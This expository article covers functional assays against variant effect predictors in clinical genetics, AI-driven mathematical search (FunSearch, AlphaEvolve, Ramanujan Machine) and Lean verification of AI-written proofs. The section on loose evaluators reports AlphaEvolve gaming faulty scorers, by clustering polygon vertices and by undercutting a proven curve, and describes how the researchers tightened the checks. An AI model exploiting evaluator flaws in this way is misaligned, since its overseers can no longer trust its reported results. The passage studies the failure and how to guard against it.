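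Some ClinVar labels are partly based on the assays. Livesey and Marsh found that the *MSH2* variant S612P is "likely benign" in ClinVar partly because of the *MSH2* assay, although every predictor they examined scored it as damaging. Tejura and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on 194 variants that ClinGen's experts could classify without assays or predictors. The disagreement rate rose to 2.2%, though only 19 of these variants were benign. Health records from the US research project All of Us also support the assays, since people with variants that the assays flagged in *TSC2*, *BARD1*, *PALB2* and *RAD51D* had higher rates of cancer.

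The method reclassified 12,135 (75%) of the 16,115 VUS in the 40 genes, 11,184 as benign or likely benign and 951 as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Most VUS are probably harmless, but the points system also makes a benign result much easier to reach, since "likely benign" takes one negative point and "likely pathogenic" takes six positive points. About 5% of the benign reclassifications depended on one point from one source. Tejura and colleagues advise caution with these because evidence that weak would miss about 40% of pathogenic variants.

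The assays contributed more than the predictor did. Every VUS that moved to the pathogenic side had assay evidence, and only 8% of those that moved to the benign side relied on the predictor alone. The researchers also assessed 90,530 variants not yet reported in a patient or population database, and 62% had enough evidence for a definite class. A laboratory that later finds one of these may not have to report it as uncertain.

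### Two maps of *BRCA2*

In January 2025 two groups published saturation genome editing maps of the same part of *BRCA2*, which allows an unusually direct test of how reproducible these assays are. Huang and colleagues used human HAP1 cells. *Saturation genome editing-based clinical classification of BRCA2 variants* (Sahu and colleagues, 2025) scored 6,551 single-letter changes in mouse stem cells carrying the human gene. Its scores put 77.2% of 1,282 missense variants of uncertain significance on the benign side and 20.4% on the pathogenic side.

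Two saturation genome editing maps of BRCA2 disagree on 1,052 of the 6,208 variants they share (16.9%), according to Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical variant interpretation comparing two saturation genome editing-based functional studies for BRCA2*. The maps disagreed on 13 of the 88 shared variants that Shin and colleagues examined using 24 years of records from a hospital in Seoul. Eight of the 13 were classified as harmful in one map and harmless in the other, while the other five were classified as uncertain in one map. The 16.9% may therefore overstate how often the maps directly contradict each other.

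Compared with the clinical classifications, the HAP1 map made two major errors among the 13 variants and the mouse-cell map made three, too small a difference to show which is better. The mouse-cell map classed as harmless a variant that cuts the protein short, although nine patients carried it and the clinical evidence clearly showed it was pathogenic. The HAP1 map classed a known pathogenic splicing variant as harmless. Shin and colleagues recommend giving no points for an assay result when the maps disagree.

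Where the maps agreed, they matched the classifications of all 21 variants that an expert panel had reviewed, and they allowed Shin and colleagues to reclassify 27 of 29 VUS, 24 as likely benign and three as likely pathogenic. The assays gave strong evidence that the other two were harmful, but each had only one further point, for a total of 5, one short of the threshold for likely pathogenic.

A separate study, *Reclassification of BRCA2 Variants of Uncertain Significance Using Saturation Genome Editing*, applied SGE scores to 88 VUS found among 15,092 people with breast cancer. Fifteen variants scored as harmful, and the patients who carried them more often had relatives with cancer. Because the assay did not use family history, this is good evidence that the scores reflect real risk.

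### Using assays to test predictors

MAVEs can also test predictors without relying on clinical labels, which many predictors were trained on. Livesey and Marsh (2025), in *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification*, compared 97 predictors with assays of 36 human proteins, covering 207,460 variants. They excluded variants listed in ClinVar or gnomAD because predictors may have been trained on them.

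Some predictors don't score every variant, and leaving out the hard ones can improve a predictor's average. Livesey and Marsh therefore compared predictors two at a time, using only the variants that both had scored. The predictor whose scores correlated better with the assay won. CPT-1, which combines evolutionary and structural information, won 92.8% of its comparisons on average, and AlphaMissense won 90.7%. The difference was not statistically significant. ESCOTT, which relies mainly on evolutionary data, and popEVE came next.

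Livesey and Marsh then ranked 83 of the predictors by how well they separated pathogenic variants from population variants in 819 proteins. The table shows how closely the predictors' win rates on this clinical test matched those on the assays.

| Human data used to build the predictor | Number of predictors | Correlation between win rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31 | 0.978 |
| Population data, but no clinical labels | 6 | 0.994 |
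| Clinical labels | 46 | 0.839 |

Assays therefore seem to be a good way to rank predictors. The predictors trained on clinical labels tended to do better on the clinical test than their assay results suggested. SNPred and MetaRNN, for example, came first and second on the clinical test but 13th and 18th on the assays. Livesey and Marsh had not removed the overlap between the clinical test and the training data, and they attribute the difference mainly to that overlap.

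A good ranking doesn't mean that a predictor is accurate for individual variants. For each protein, the best predictor had an average correlation of 0.58 with the assay. Even that is flattering, because it picks the winner for each protein, and Livesey and Marsh had chosen the assay that agreed best with predictors overall. Their 2026 analysis gives a more typical picture, using 10 leading predictors and 40 proteins:

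| Scores compared | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Two predictors | 0.84 |
| Two assays of the same protein | 0.61 |
| An assay and a predictor | 0.43 |

Predictors agree with each other far more than with experiments, largely because most of them use the same evolutionary information, so a laboratory shouldn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation. Assays also correlate imperfectly with each other, so no predictor could match all of them perfectly.

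ProteinGym is a widely used benchmark that tests predictors against deep mutational scans of human and non-human proteins. It also includes a clinical set of 62,656 missense variants in 2,525 human genes. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* evaluated a new model on this clinical set and excluded REVEL, BayesDel and other predictors trained on clinical labels from the comparison.

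### What an assay can miss

Assays do not always identify disease-causing variants better than predictors do. Livesey and Marsh found that assays of a protein's specific activity separated pathogenic from population variants about as well as the leading predictors did. Assays of growth, binding, stability or location in the cell typically did worse than all 10 predictors. Part of the predictors' advantage may come from training on clinical labels, but the five predictors that used no human data also did better than these assays.

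One reason is that most assays measure only one function. A variant in an enzyme's active site can stop the enzyme working without making it less abundant, so an abundance assay like the one for Parkin will score the variant as normal. Tejura and colleagues also tested smaller sets of variants for abundance, location in the cell and binding to other proteins. Of the 30 genes tested all three ways, 40% had pathogenic variants that only one test detected, and a third had no pathogenic variants that any test detected.

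Results also depend on the type of cell. An assay of *MTHFR*, a metabolic gene, used yeast that needed the human protein to grow. The variant P572L looked harmless in yeast, but in human cells the enzyme had only about 3% of its normal activity. Experimental noise could also explain the yeast result.

Even in human cells, an assay can be misleading if it can't detect effects on splicing. Three pathogenic *BRCA1* variants looked damaging in the SGE map but harmless in other *BRCA1* assays, because those assays used a copy of the gene without introns. Nine of the 10 predictors also missed them.

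Assays are most useful for variants that break the usual evolutionary patterns. Predictors tend to give higher damage scores to changes at conserved positions, while assays tend to give relatively higher scores to changes in disordered regions, which vary more between species. The A53T variant of α-synuclein causes Parkinson's disease, but related proteins often have threonine at that position too. The five predictors that used no human data all scored the variant as harmless. The assay's result was less reassuring but still inconclusive.

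Coverage is the other big limitation. DeepMind's wider AlphaMissense table has scores for 216 million amino acid swaps. The survey by Beltran and colleagues measured about 0.26% as many variants, and the 40-gene collection has about 0.12% as many. The 40 genes make up 1% of disease genes, but they matter to more patients than that share suggests because laboratories test them often. But they may not be representative, because researchers tend to choose genes that have a workable assay and plenty of known variants.

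### Predictors trained on assay data

Developers have started to train predictors on MAVE results, which makes agreement between the two less informative. Five of the 97 predictors in the 2025 benchmark, including CPT-1, had been trained this way. Livesey and Marsh left out the proteins that each of the five had trained on, which was possible because each had used only a few data sets. Developers can also use assays indirectly. ESM-1v's developers did not train it on assay data, but they chose it from several candidates because its predictions correlated well with assay results.

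In the clinic, combining an assay score with a predictor's score can count the same evidence twice. Suppose an assay gives a variant 4 points for harm and a predictor adds 2, for a total of 6, which makes it likely pathogenic. If the predictor was trained on the same assay, those 2 points may add no new evidence, and the variant should have stayed uncertain at 4. Any mistake in the assay, such as a function it didn't measure, could also affect both scores. Removing that one variant from the training data would not make the scores independent, because the predictor may still have been trained on neighbouring variants from the same experiment.

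## Machine-found constructions and machine-generated conjectures in mathematics

A mathematical construction is an explicit object, such as a list of vectors or an arrangement of spheres. When a machine finds one, a program can check completely whether it has the claimed properties, so the claim needs no assay, calibration or base rate. A conjecture is harder to settle because it usually covers infinitely many cases, so testing individual cases can refute it by finding a counterexample but can't prove it.

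The cap set problem shows why it is easier to check that something exists than that it cannot exist. The problem uses strings of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Mathematicians add the strings digit by digit and keep only the remainder after division by 3. A cap set is a collection in which no three different strings add up to all zeros. For *n* = 2, {00, 01, 10, 11} is a cap set because its four triples add up to 11, 12, 21 and 22. This proves a cap set of four exists. Showing that five is impossible means ruling out all 126 sets of five. For *n* = 8, there are 6,561 strings and far too many sets to try. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to *n* = 6.

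### FunSearch and cap sets

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, pairs a language model with an evaluator, a program that scores the model's attempts. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) gave FunSearch a simple program that goes through the strings in order of priority and adds each one to the set unless it breaks the cap set rule. The language model rewrote only the function that sets the priorities. The evaluator ran every version, discarded those that crashed or produced invalid output, and scored the rest by the size of their cap sets. FunSearch then put some of the best versions into the next prompt.

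After about a million samples, FunSearch found a program that generated a cap set of 512 strings in eight dimensions. The previous best had 496. Any two strings determine the third that would bring the sum of all three to zero. A checker therefore only has to confirm, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that the third string is not in the set, regardless of the language model's many failed attempts.

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension *n*. If it has *c*ₙ members, the growth constant is the limit of *c*ₙ^(1/*n*). The new set gives a lower bound of 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, which is weaker than the existing one. FunSearch improved the existing bound through admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones. A program can check an admissible set, but the bound also depends on a theorem, proved by humans, that connects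 admissible sets to cap sets.

Later results have surpassed FunSearch's. *X-evolve* (2025) used another language-model search, and Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, used a recursive construction. The two oldest figures below come from *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024).

| Work | Growth constant is at least |
| --- | --- |
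| Edel | 2.2173 |
| Tyrrell | 2.2180 |
| FunSearch | 2.2202 |
| *X-evolve* | 2.2203 |
| Naslund | 2.22175 |
| Lu | 2.2292 |

Lu improved on FunSearch's bound by about four times as much as FunSearch had improved on Tyrrell's. The proof combines a general argument with a finite certificate that a computer checks by comparing whole numbers. The best upper bound is still 2.7551, so the true constant could be much higher. Language models now help with more than the search. *A tower of reducible sets and new lower bounds* (2026), which concerns related sets without equally spaced triples, credits Claude with contributions to the constructions, the proofs and the verification programs.

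### AlphaEvolve's 67 problems

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, rewrites whole files of code. It usually evolves programs that search for a construction, so a single call to the language model can start a search through millions of candidates. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano estimated that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team needed a day or two, often in fields outside its expertise.

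| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes | 2.9121 | 2.8945 |
| Points in a 64 × 64 grid with no isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
| Points in a 10 × 10 × 10 grid with no five on a sphere or plane | 27 | 28 |

Such results give a bound in only one direction. The arrangement of 593 spheres proves that 593 is possible, but not that it is the maximum, and the best upper bound is 868. Some of AlphaEvolve's records were also soon beaten. It raised a lower bound in a problem about sums and differences of whole numbers from 1.1447 to 1.1584, and mathematicians using more traditional methods then raised it to 1.1731.

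In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found that much simpler searches can do nearly as well. On a budget of $20 per problem, one of them matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of nine problems, though it reached only 438 spheres in 11 dimensions. How experts set up a problem mattered more than the search method. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve and the simpler methods all improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, every method they tested reached 0.3482.

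### How searches exploit loose evaluators

Evolutionary search keeps whatever scores well, including objects that score well only because the evaluator is faulty. Terence Tao, who worked on the 67 problems, gives an example in *math discovery at scale*. Paul Erdős had asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices equidistant from it. The team looked for a counterexample and at first counted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve placed many of the vertices in almost the same spot, so the distances differed by too little for the evaluator to detect.

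Georgiev and colleagues then divided the error in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so crowding the points together made the score worse. AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex had three others equidistant from it, but none in which every vertex had four.

Computers normally round numbers to about 16 significant digits, so they store 1 and 1 + 10⁻¹⁷ as the same number. Exact arithmetic avoids this by using only whole numbers and fractions. For the touching spheres, the directions from the origin to any two centres must be at least 60° apart. It is enough that the two points marking those directions are at least as far from each other as each is from the origin, because the angle at the origin is then the largest in the triangle, and so at least 60°. If the coordinates are whole numbers, the squared distances are too, and a program can check all 175,528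 pairs without rounding.

Roots and logarithms need interval arithmetic, in which the program stores a lower and an upper limit for each value and accepts only what holds for the whole interval. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) applies a similar method to the exponent ω, where the work of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly as *n*^ω. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searched for a better upper bound on ω using ordinary rounded numbers. The researchers then converted its solution to fractions, recalculated everything exactly, and replaced each logarithm with a fraction rounded in the safe direction. An AI-generated proof that ω is exactly 9/4, which OpenAI released in November 2026, soon superseded this bound. Andreas Maier (2026) describes the proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims,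 and Not 2*.

AlphaEvolve had earlier found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method uses. That result is easier to verify, because a program can expand the 48 products and compare 4,096 coefficients with those of ordinary matrix multiplication.

Exact arithmetic doesn't help if the evaluator's logic is wrong. In another test, AlphaEvolve had to find how few triangles a network can have for each possible density of links. The evaluator joined AlphaEvolve's points with straight lines and rewarded a small area under them, but the true curve bulges upwards between certain points. At a density of 0.6, for instance, the line between two real networks passes through 0.133, while the true minimum is 0.142. AlphaEvolve chose points that cut off as much of the bulge as possible and scored better than the proven optimum. Georgiev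 and colleagues noticed because they already knew the answer. They replaced the straight lines with a proven limit on how fast the curve can rise, and AlphaEvolve then converged to the correct curve.

The moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that fits around a corner, required similar care. A program that checks only selected moments can miss a collision between those moments. The final evaluator for a three-dimensional version counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. It certified a volume of at least 1.81, slightly below the estimated 1.84 but above the roughly 1.77 of the best earlier design.

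### The elliptic-curve rank record

In 2026 machine searches also broke a record in number theory. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. The point (3, 5) lies on this curve because 25 = 27 − 2. A line through two points with rational coordinates normally meets the curve at a third rational point, which gives a way to "add" points. A finite set of rational points generates all the others this way. Points are independent if no whole-number combination of them equals zero, except the one in which every coefficient is zero. The rank of the curve is the largest number of independent rational points on it.

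Until August 2026, the record elliptic curve had a proven rank of at least 29. On 20 August, a user submitted a curve of rank at least 30 to the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard (*curve #273*), and one of rank at least 31 followed three days later. Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve* credits both to Anthropic's Claude and notes that the previous advance took humans 18 years. By 17 October, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken the record with a curve of rank at least 32.

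*Rank ≥ 32* lists the equation and 32 points, so anyone can check the claim by substituting each point into the equation using exact arithmetic and then showing that the points are independent. The second step is easiest to explain for the rank-31 curve, *curve #302* on the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard. No point on that curve except the zero point returns to zero when added to itself repeatedly.

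Suppose some combination of the 31 points, with integer coefficients that are not all zero, equals zero. Dividing all the coefficients by two as often as possible leaves at least one odd coefficient. The points with odd coefficients would then add up to twice some rational point. So to prove that the points are independent, it is enough to show that none of the 2.1 billion possible sums of distinct points from the list is twice a rational point. Working with remainders after division by a prime makes this a finite problem, and with enough primes, linear algebra can rule out all the sums at once.

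The points prove only a lower bound on the rank. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), the record curve has rank exactly 32 if the generalized Riemann hypothesis and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture both hold. Mathematicians don't know whether ranks have an upper limit, and finding curves one at a time can never prove that they don't. A probabilistic model by Jennifer Park, Bjorn Poonen, John Voight and Melanie Matchett Wood predicts that only finitely many curves have rank above 21, which the new records don't contradict.

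Constructions can also be checked in bulk. An "inverse Galois problem" asks for a polynomial whose solutions have a given group of symmetries, and software can compute the group for each proposed answer. Chiou's *Mathematicians use AI to find mysterious symmetries, solving decades-old problem* reports that amateurs and mathematicians racing each other solved all 25,000 cases of one such problem.

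### The Ramanujan Machine

The Ramanujan Machine generates conjectures instead of constructions. It looks for formulas for constants such as π and e, as Raayoni, Gottlieb and colleagues (2021) explain in *Generating conjectures on fundamental constants with the Ramanujan Machine*. Many of its formulas are continued fractions, such as

e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − 4/(7 − …))))

One of its algorithms computes a large table of simple expressions containing the constant and a large number of continued fractions, then looks for values that agree to a few digits. It recalculates the matches to many more digits and discards those that no longer agree. The first few stages of the formula for e already come close:

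| Stage | Fraction | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 11/4 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 49/18 | 2.72222 |
| 3 | 261/96 | 2.71875 |
| 4 | 1631/600 | 2.71833 |
| Value of e | | 2.71828 |

A rough calculation shows how often such a match happens by chance. If the formulas' values are spread evenly, each has about a 1 in 10¹⁰ chance of agreeing with a given constant to 10 digits. A billion formulas would then produce about 10⁹ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 0.1 accidental matches at 10 digits, and 10⁻⁴¹ at 50. The expected number depends on how many comparisons are made, so it rises when each formula is compared with many values. A program that compares a million expressions with a million continued fractions makes 10¹² comparisons, which would produce about 100 accidental matches at 10 digits but only 10⁻³⁸ at 50.

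Even a match to 50 digits isn't a proof, but for many continued fractions a proof is fairly mechanical. In the table, the denominators before simplification are 1, 4, 18, 96 and 600, which fit the formula (*n* + 1) × (*n* + 1)!, where *n* is the stage. Each denominator follows from the previous two by a fixed rule, and a line of algebra shows that the formula satisfies this rule at every stage. The value at stage *n* is then 3 minus the sum of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)(*k* + 1)!) for *k* from 1 to *n*. As *n* grows, the sum approaches 3 − e, so the continued fraction equals e.

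Dougherty-Bliss and Zeilberger (2020), in *Automatic Conjecturing and Proving of Exact Values of Some Infinite Families of Infinite Continued Fractions*, automated arguments of this kind and proved whole families of formulas. Raz, Shalyt and colleagues (2025), in *From Euler to AI*, collected formulas for π from hundreds of thousands of papers. They proved that more than a third of the formulas they validated come from a single mathematical object, a grid of matrices in which every route between two points gives the same product. Different routes to infinity give different formulas, including some by Euler and the Ramanujan Machine.

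### Patterns that almost hold

The chance-match estimate rules out accidents, but two different numbers can also be extremely close for a mathematical reason. A famous example is

e^(π√163) = 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

The number e^(π√163) looks like a whole number until the thirteenth decimal place. The theory of elliptic curves explains why it is so close to a whole number and why it isn't one.

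A pattern can also hold for several cases and then fail by a tiny amount. The integral of sin(*x*)/*x* from zero to infinity is π/2. It is still exactly π/2 when the integrand is multiplied by sin(*x*/3)/(*x*/3), then also by sin(*x*/5)/(*x*/5), and so on up to the factor for 13. Including the factor for 15 makes the integral fall short of π/2 by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, a difference that doesn't show at 10 decimal places. The pattern holds only while the sum 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + … stays below 1. The sum is 0.955 through 1/13 and 1.022 through 1/15.

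Georgiev and colleagues encountered a similar problem with sets of numbers that have few different sums and products. In arithmetic modulo primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve's sets slightly beat the best known general bound. On closer analysis, the team concluded that the advantage came from the sets' small size and would disappear for larger ones. The relevant term depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of the set's size, which grows too slowly for any practical computation to have revealed the true trend. This double logarithm is about 2.3 for the sets they tested, which had around 30,000 members, and only 5.4 for a set of 10¹⁰⁰.

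Conjectures found by machine learning can also hold on large data sets and still be false. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from geometric measurements. They examined which measurements influenced the prediction and used them to define a new quantity, the "natural slope". They conjectured that twice the signature differs from the slope by no more than a fixed multiple of the knot's volume plus a constant. The conjecture held on several large data sets, but the mathematicians then constructed knots that violated it. They then proved a corrected inequality that includes another geometric measurement.

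### Looking for counterexamples and proofs

Programs have proposed conjectures about graphs (networks of points and links) since Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti in the 1980s. In 1988, Fan Chung proved one of Graffiti's conjectures, that the average distance between points in a connected graph is never larger than the number of points in the largest set with no links between them.

Another program, AutoGraphiX, proposed that every connected graph with *n* ≥ 3 points satisfies

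λ + μ ≥ √(*n* − 1) + 1

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's table of links and μ is the largest number of links that share no endpoints. Wagner (2021), in *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, used reinforcement learning to find a counterexample with 19 points.

One 19-point graph that breaks the rule has two hubs, each linked to eight dead ends, and one more point linked to both hubs. Every link touches a hub, so μ is 2, and λ is √10. The left side is about 5.16 and the right side about 5.24. With seven dead ends per hub, both sides are exactly 5, so someone who tested this family only up to 17 points would have found no violation.

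Because counterexamples are easy to check, searching for one is a sensible first test of a new conjecture. Tao suggests making such searches routine and recording the unsuccessful ones, which mathematicians seldom publish. AlphaEvolve found no counterexamples to well-known conjectures such as Sendov's, but this is fairly weak evidence that they are true, because AlphaEvolve can miss constructions that exist. In one problem where the longest possible sequence is known to have 1,160 terms, it reached about 200 without hints and 380 with one.

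If a conjecture survives, the next step is to look for a proof. For one problem, AlphaEvolve had to find small sets that contain a line in every direction, in a three-dimensional grid where arithmetic wraps around at a prime *p*. It wrote a program whose sets had at most

*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

points, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 5 this is 53 of the 125 points. A computer can check the set for any one prime, but the claim for all such primes was still a conjecture. Gemini Deep Think, a DeepMind reasoning model, then found a proof, and another system, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean. In four and five dimensions the proofs were too hard to translate, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

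Models in 2026 prove much harder statements. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 5.6 Pro models with solutions to many Erdős problems, and an internal model with a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved a 2009 conjecture about quantum computing. Models still can't settle every conjecture they are given. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts address about 9% of the open problems the company gave its model.

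### Judging what is interesting

A program can check whether a formula is true to 50 digits, but not whether it is interesting. One can make endless variants of the continued fraction for e by doubling the numerator and denominator at some level, for example replacing 1/(4 − 2/…) with 2/(8 − 4/…). Software can remove simple duplicates like these, but it took new mathematics to show how closely many of the formulas for π are related. The program Graffiti kept a conjecture only if it gave a stronger bound than the program's other conjectures for at least one stored graph. This rule removes redundant conjectures but does not exclude uninteresting ones.

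The size of an improvement isn't a reliable guide either. For packing circles in a square, Georgiev and colleagues say that further gains now depend mostly on how much computing people are willing to use. Their most useful outputs sometimes had poor scores. In one problem about sets in three-dimensional grids, AlphaEvolve's construction was worse than choosing points at random. Tao saw that combining its idea with random choices would beat both, and proved the new result without AI.

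## Formal proof checking of machine-written theorems

Most theorems don't come with an object that a program can test. By Leech and colleagues' count, the model used a counterexample to settle only 78 (21%) of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October 2026 release. The other results are general proofs, which traditionally have to wait for an expert to check them. If a proof is written formally in Lean, a computer can check it instead.

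### What Lean checks and what users must trust

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. This small example has one of each:

```
def IsDouble (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem six_is_double : IsDouble 6 := ⟨3, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines *n* as a double if it equals 2*k* for some natural number *k*. The second line states that 6 is a double, and everything after `:=` is the proof. The proof gives 3 as the value of *k*, and `rfl` makes Lean compute both sides of the equation and confirm that they match.

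Few people would write a long proof at this level of detail. Mathematicians and AI models instead use commands called tactics, which fill in many of the steps, and Lean assembles the results into a complete proof for the kernel to check. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs. The design suits AI because the origin of a proof doesn't matter, so a language model can fail many times before it produces a proof the kernel accepts.

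But the kernel can't tell whether a definition means what its name suggests. If the first line had ended in `n = 1 * k`, every number would be a double, and Lean would accept a proof that 7 is one. Anyone relying on a checked theorem has to trust up to four things:

| What the reader trusts | How it could fail |
| --- | --- |
| The kernel | A bug lets an invalid step through |
| The axioms | An extra axiom assumes what the proof should establish |
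| The compiler, if the proof uses it | A compiled calculation gives the wrong answer |
| The statement | The Lean version differs from the theorem in the paper |

Few mathematicians worry about Lean's three standard axioms. Earlier work showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is consistent with the existence of infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are extremely large infinite sets. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) shows that Lean's logic and ZFC with these cardinals added also prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

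When a proof depends on a long calculation, a command called `native_decide` lets Lean compile and run the calculation and accept the answer without the kernel checking the steps. A bug in the compiler or other software outside the kernel can then make Lean accept a false theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny, nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. (The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for *n* ≥ 3.) The kernel was sound, but Lean's function for extracting part of a text had a bug, which was present in every stable version up to 4.33.1.

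### How much of OpenAI's release has Lean code

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts cover 17 disciplines, the largest of which is theoretical computer science. According to Leech and colleagues, the company claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

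OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts one day after the release because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. These counts include only the mistakes found so far, so they don't give an error rate.

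The manuscripts also depend on each other, so an error in one can spread to others. One contains a 62-page proof that no algorithm can always decide whether an equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. This proof relies on two other new results from the same release.

Published counts of the formalised manuscripts differ widely. The lowest comes from Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), a French news article.

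| Source | Date in 2026 | What it reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actu Alt Plus | October 8 | 162 of 722 manuscripts (22%) have their main result checked |
| Leech and colleagues | October 10 | 42% of 372 problems have a complete Lean proof |
| Quanta Magazine | November 11 | About a third of the results have formal proofs |
| Xena | November 12 | About 45% of the 722 manuscripts have some Lean code |

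Most of the disagreement probably comes from mixing up manuscripts and problems. OpenAI groups its manuscripts into 372 families, one for each problem, and Fortnow's list shows that a "Lean" badge applies to a whole family. The 162 are therefore probably families, which would make the share 44%, close to the 42% that Leech and colleagues report. If those families are of average size, they contain about 314 manuscripts, which is also 44% of the total and close to Xena's 45%. OpenAI promised to add more code over time, so later counts may be higher.

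A badge doesn't show which of a family's manuscripts the code covers. The family on the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, has one badge but contains separate manuscripts on several related problems.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who runs the Xena blog, counts 290 theorems with Lean code and says that for around 38 of them, or about one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One example is the manuscript on Lech's conjecture, for which the code proves only a corollary. theHigherGeometer believes that a manuscript on the homotopy hypothesis is another. The remaining 252 or so theorems are 35% of 722, which may explain Quanta's "about a third".

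The ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 were better supported, since each came with a full Lean proof. An early version of the company's Astra model found them for less than $2,000 per problem, according to Willison (2026), who notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the ten main files contain no placeholders, no added axioms and no `native_decide`. A person still had to compare each Lean statement with the conjecture in the title.

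### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard recommends asking four questions about AI-written Lean code before accepting that it proves a theorem:

1. Does the Lean statement match the one in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the axioms it should?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

To show how a statement can go wrong, Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers with *n* ≥ 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, since a statement doesn't have to be true.

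This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone tried to fix the statement by requiring *a* to be positive, but typed `a < 0` instead of `0 < a`, the statement would cover no cases, because no natural number is below zero. Lean would then accept a very short proof.

Some Lean statements are easy to read. OpenAI's manuscript on the Riemann zeta function proves that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Lean statement of this result is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts review. Leech and colleagues see little room for trickery in this statement.

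Other statements need far more code. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines because Mathlib lacks some of the necessary definitions. This code formalizes only the statement, without a proof of the conjecture.

The classification of finite simple groups is a similar case. It lists the building blocks of all finite groups, including 26 exceptional "sporadic" ones, and the original proof fills tens of thousands of pages. In November 2026 the start-up Axiom Math announced a Lean proof. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

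Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. This reasoning works for some errors. If a wrong definition had dropped one of the sporadic groups from the list, the theorem would be false and the proof should have failed. But if a definition let in extra groups, the theorem would only be weaker and could still be proved.

Large proofs can be hard to compile. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, Buzzard tried to compile the 13 million lines at home and quickly ran out of memory. The code compiled on a machine that Anthropic then lent Buzzard, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

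*The Footprint Moved* reports what the website Artificial Wasteland found when it applied all four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site were stronger than what the code proved. Eight theorems also depended on a different set of axioms than the site had stated. In one case, this was only because the new version of Lean proved the same minor fact a different way, so a change in the list of axioms isn't necessarily a sign of cheating.

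Buzzard had no reason to expect OpenAI's code to fail these tests. But as of mid-November, nobody had systematically applied them to the whole release.

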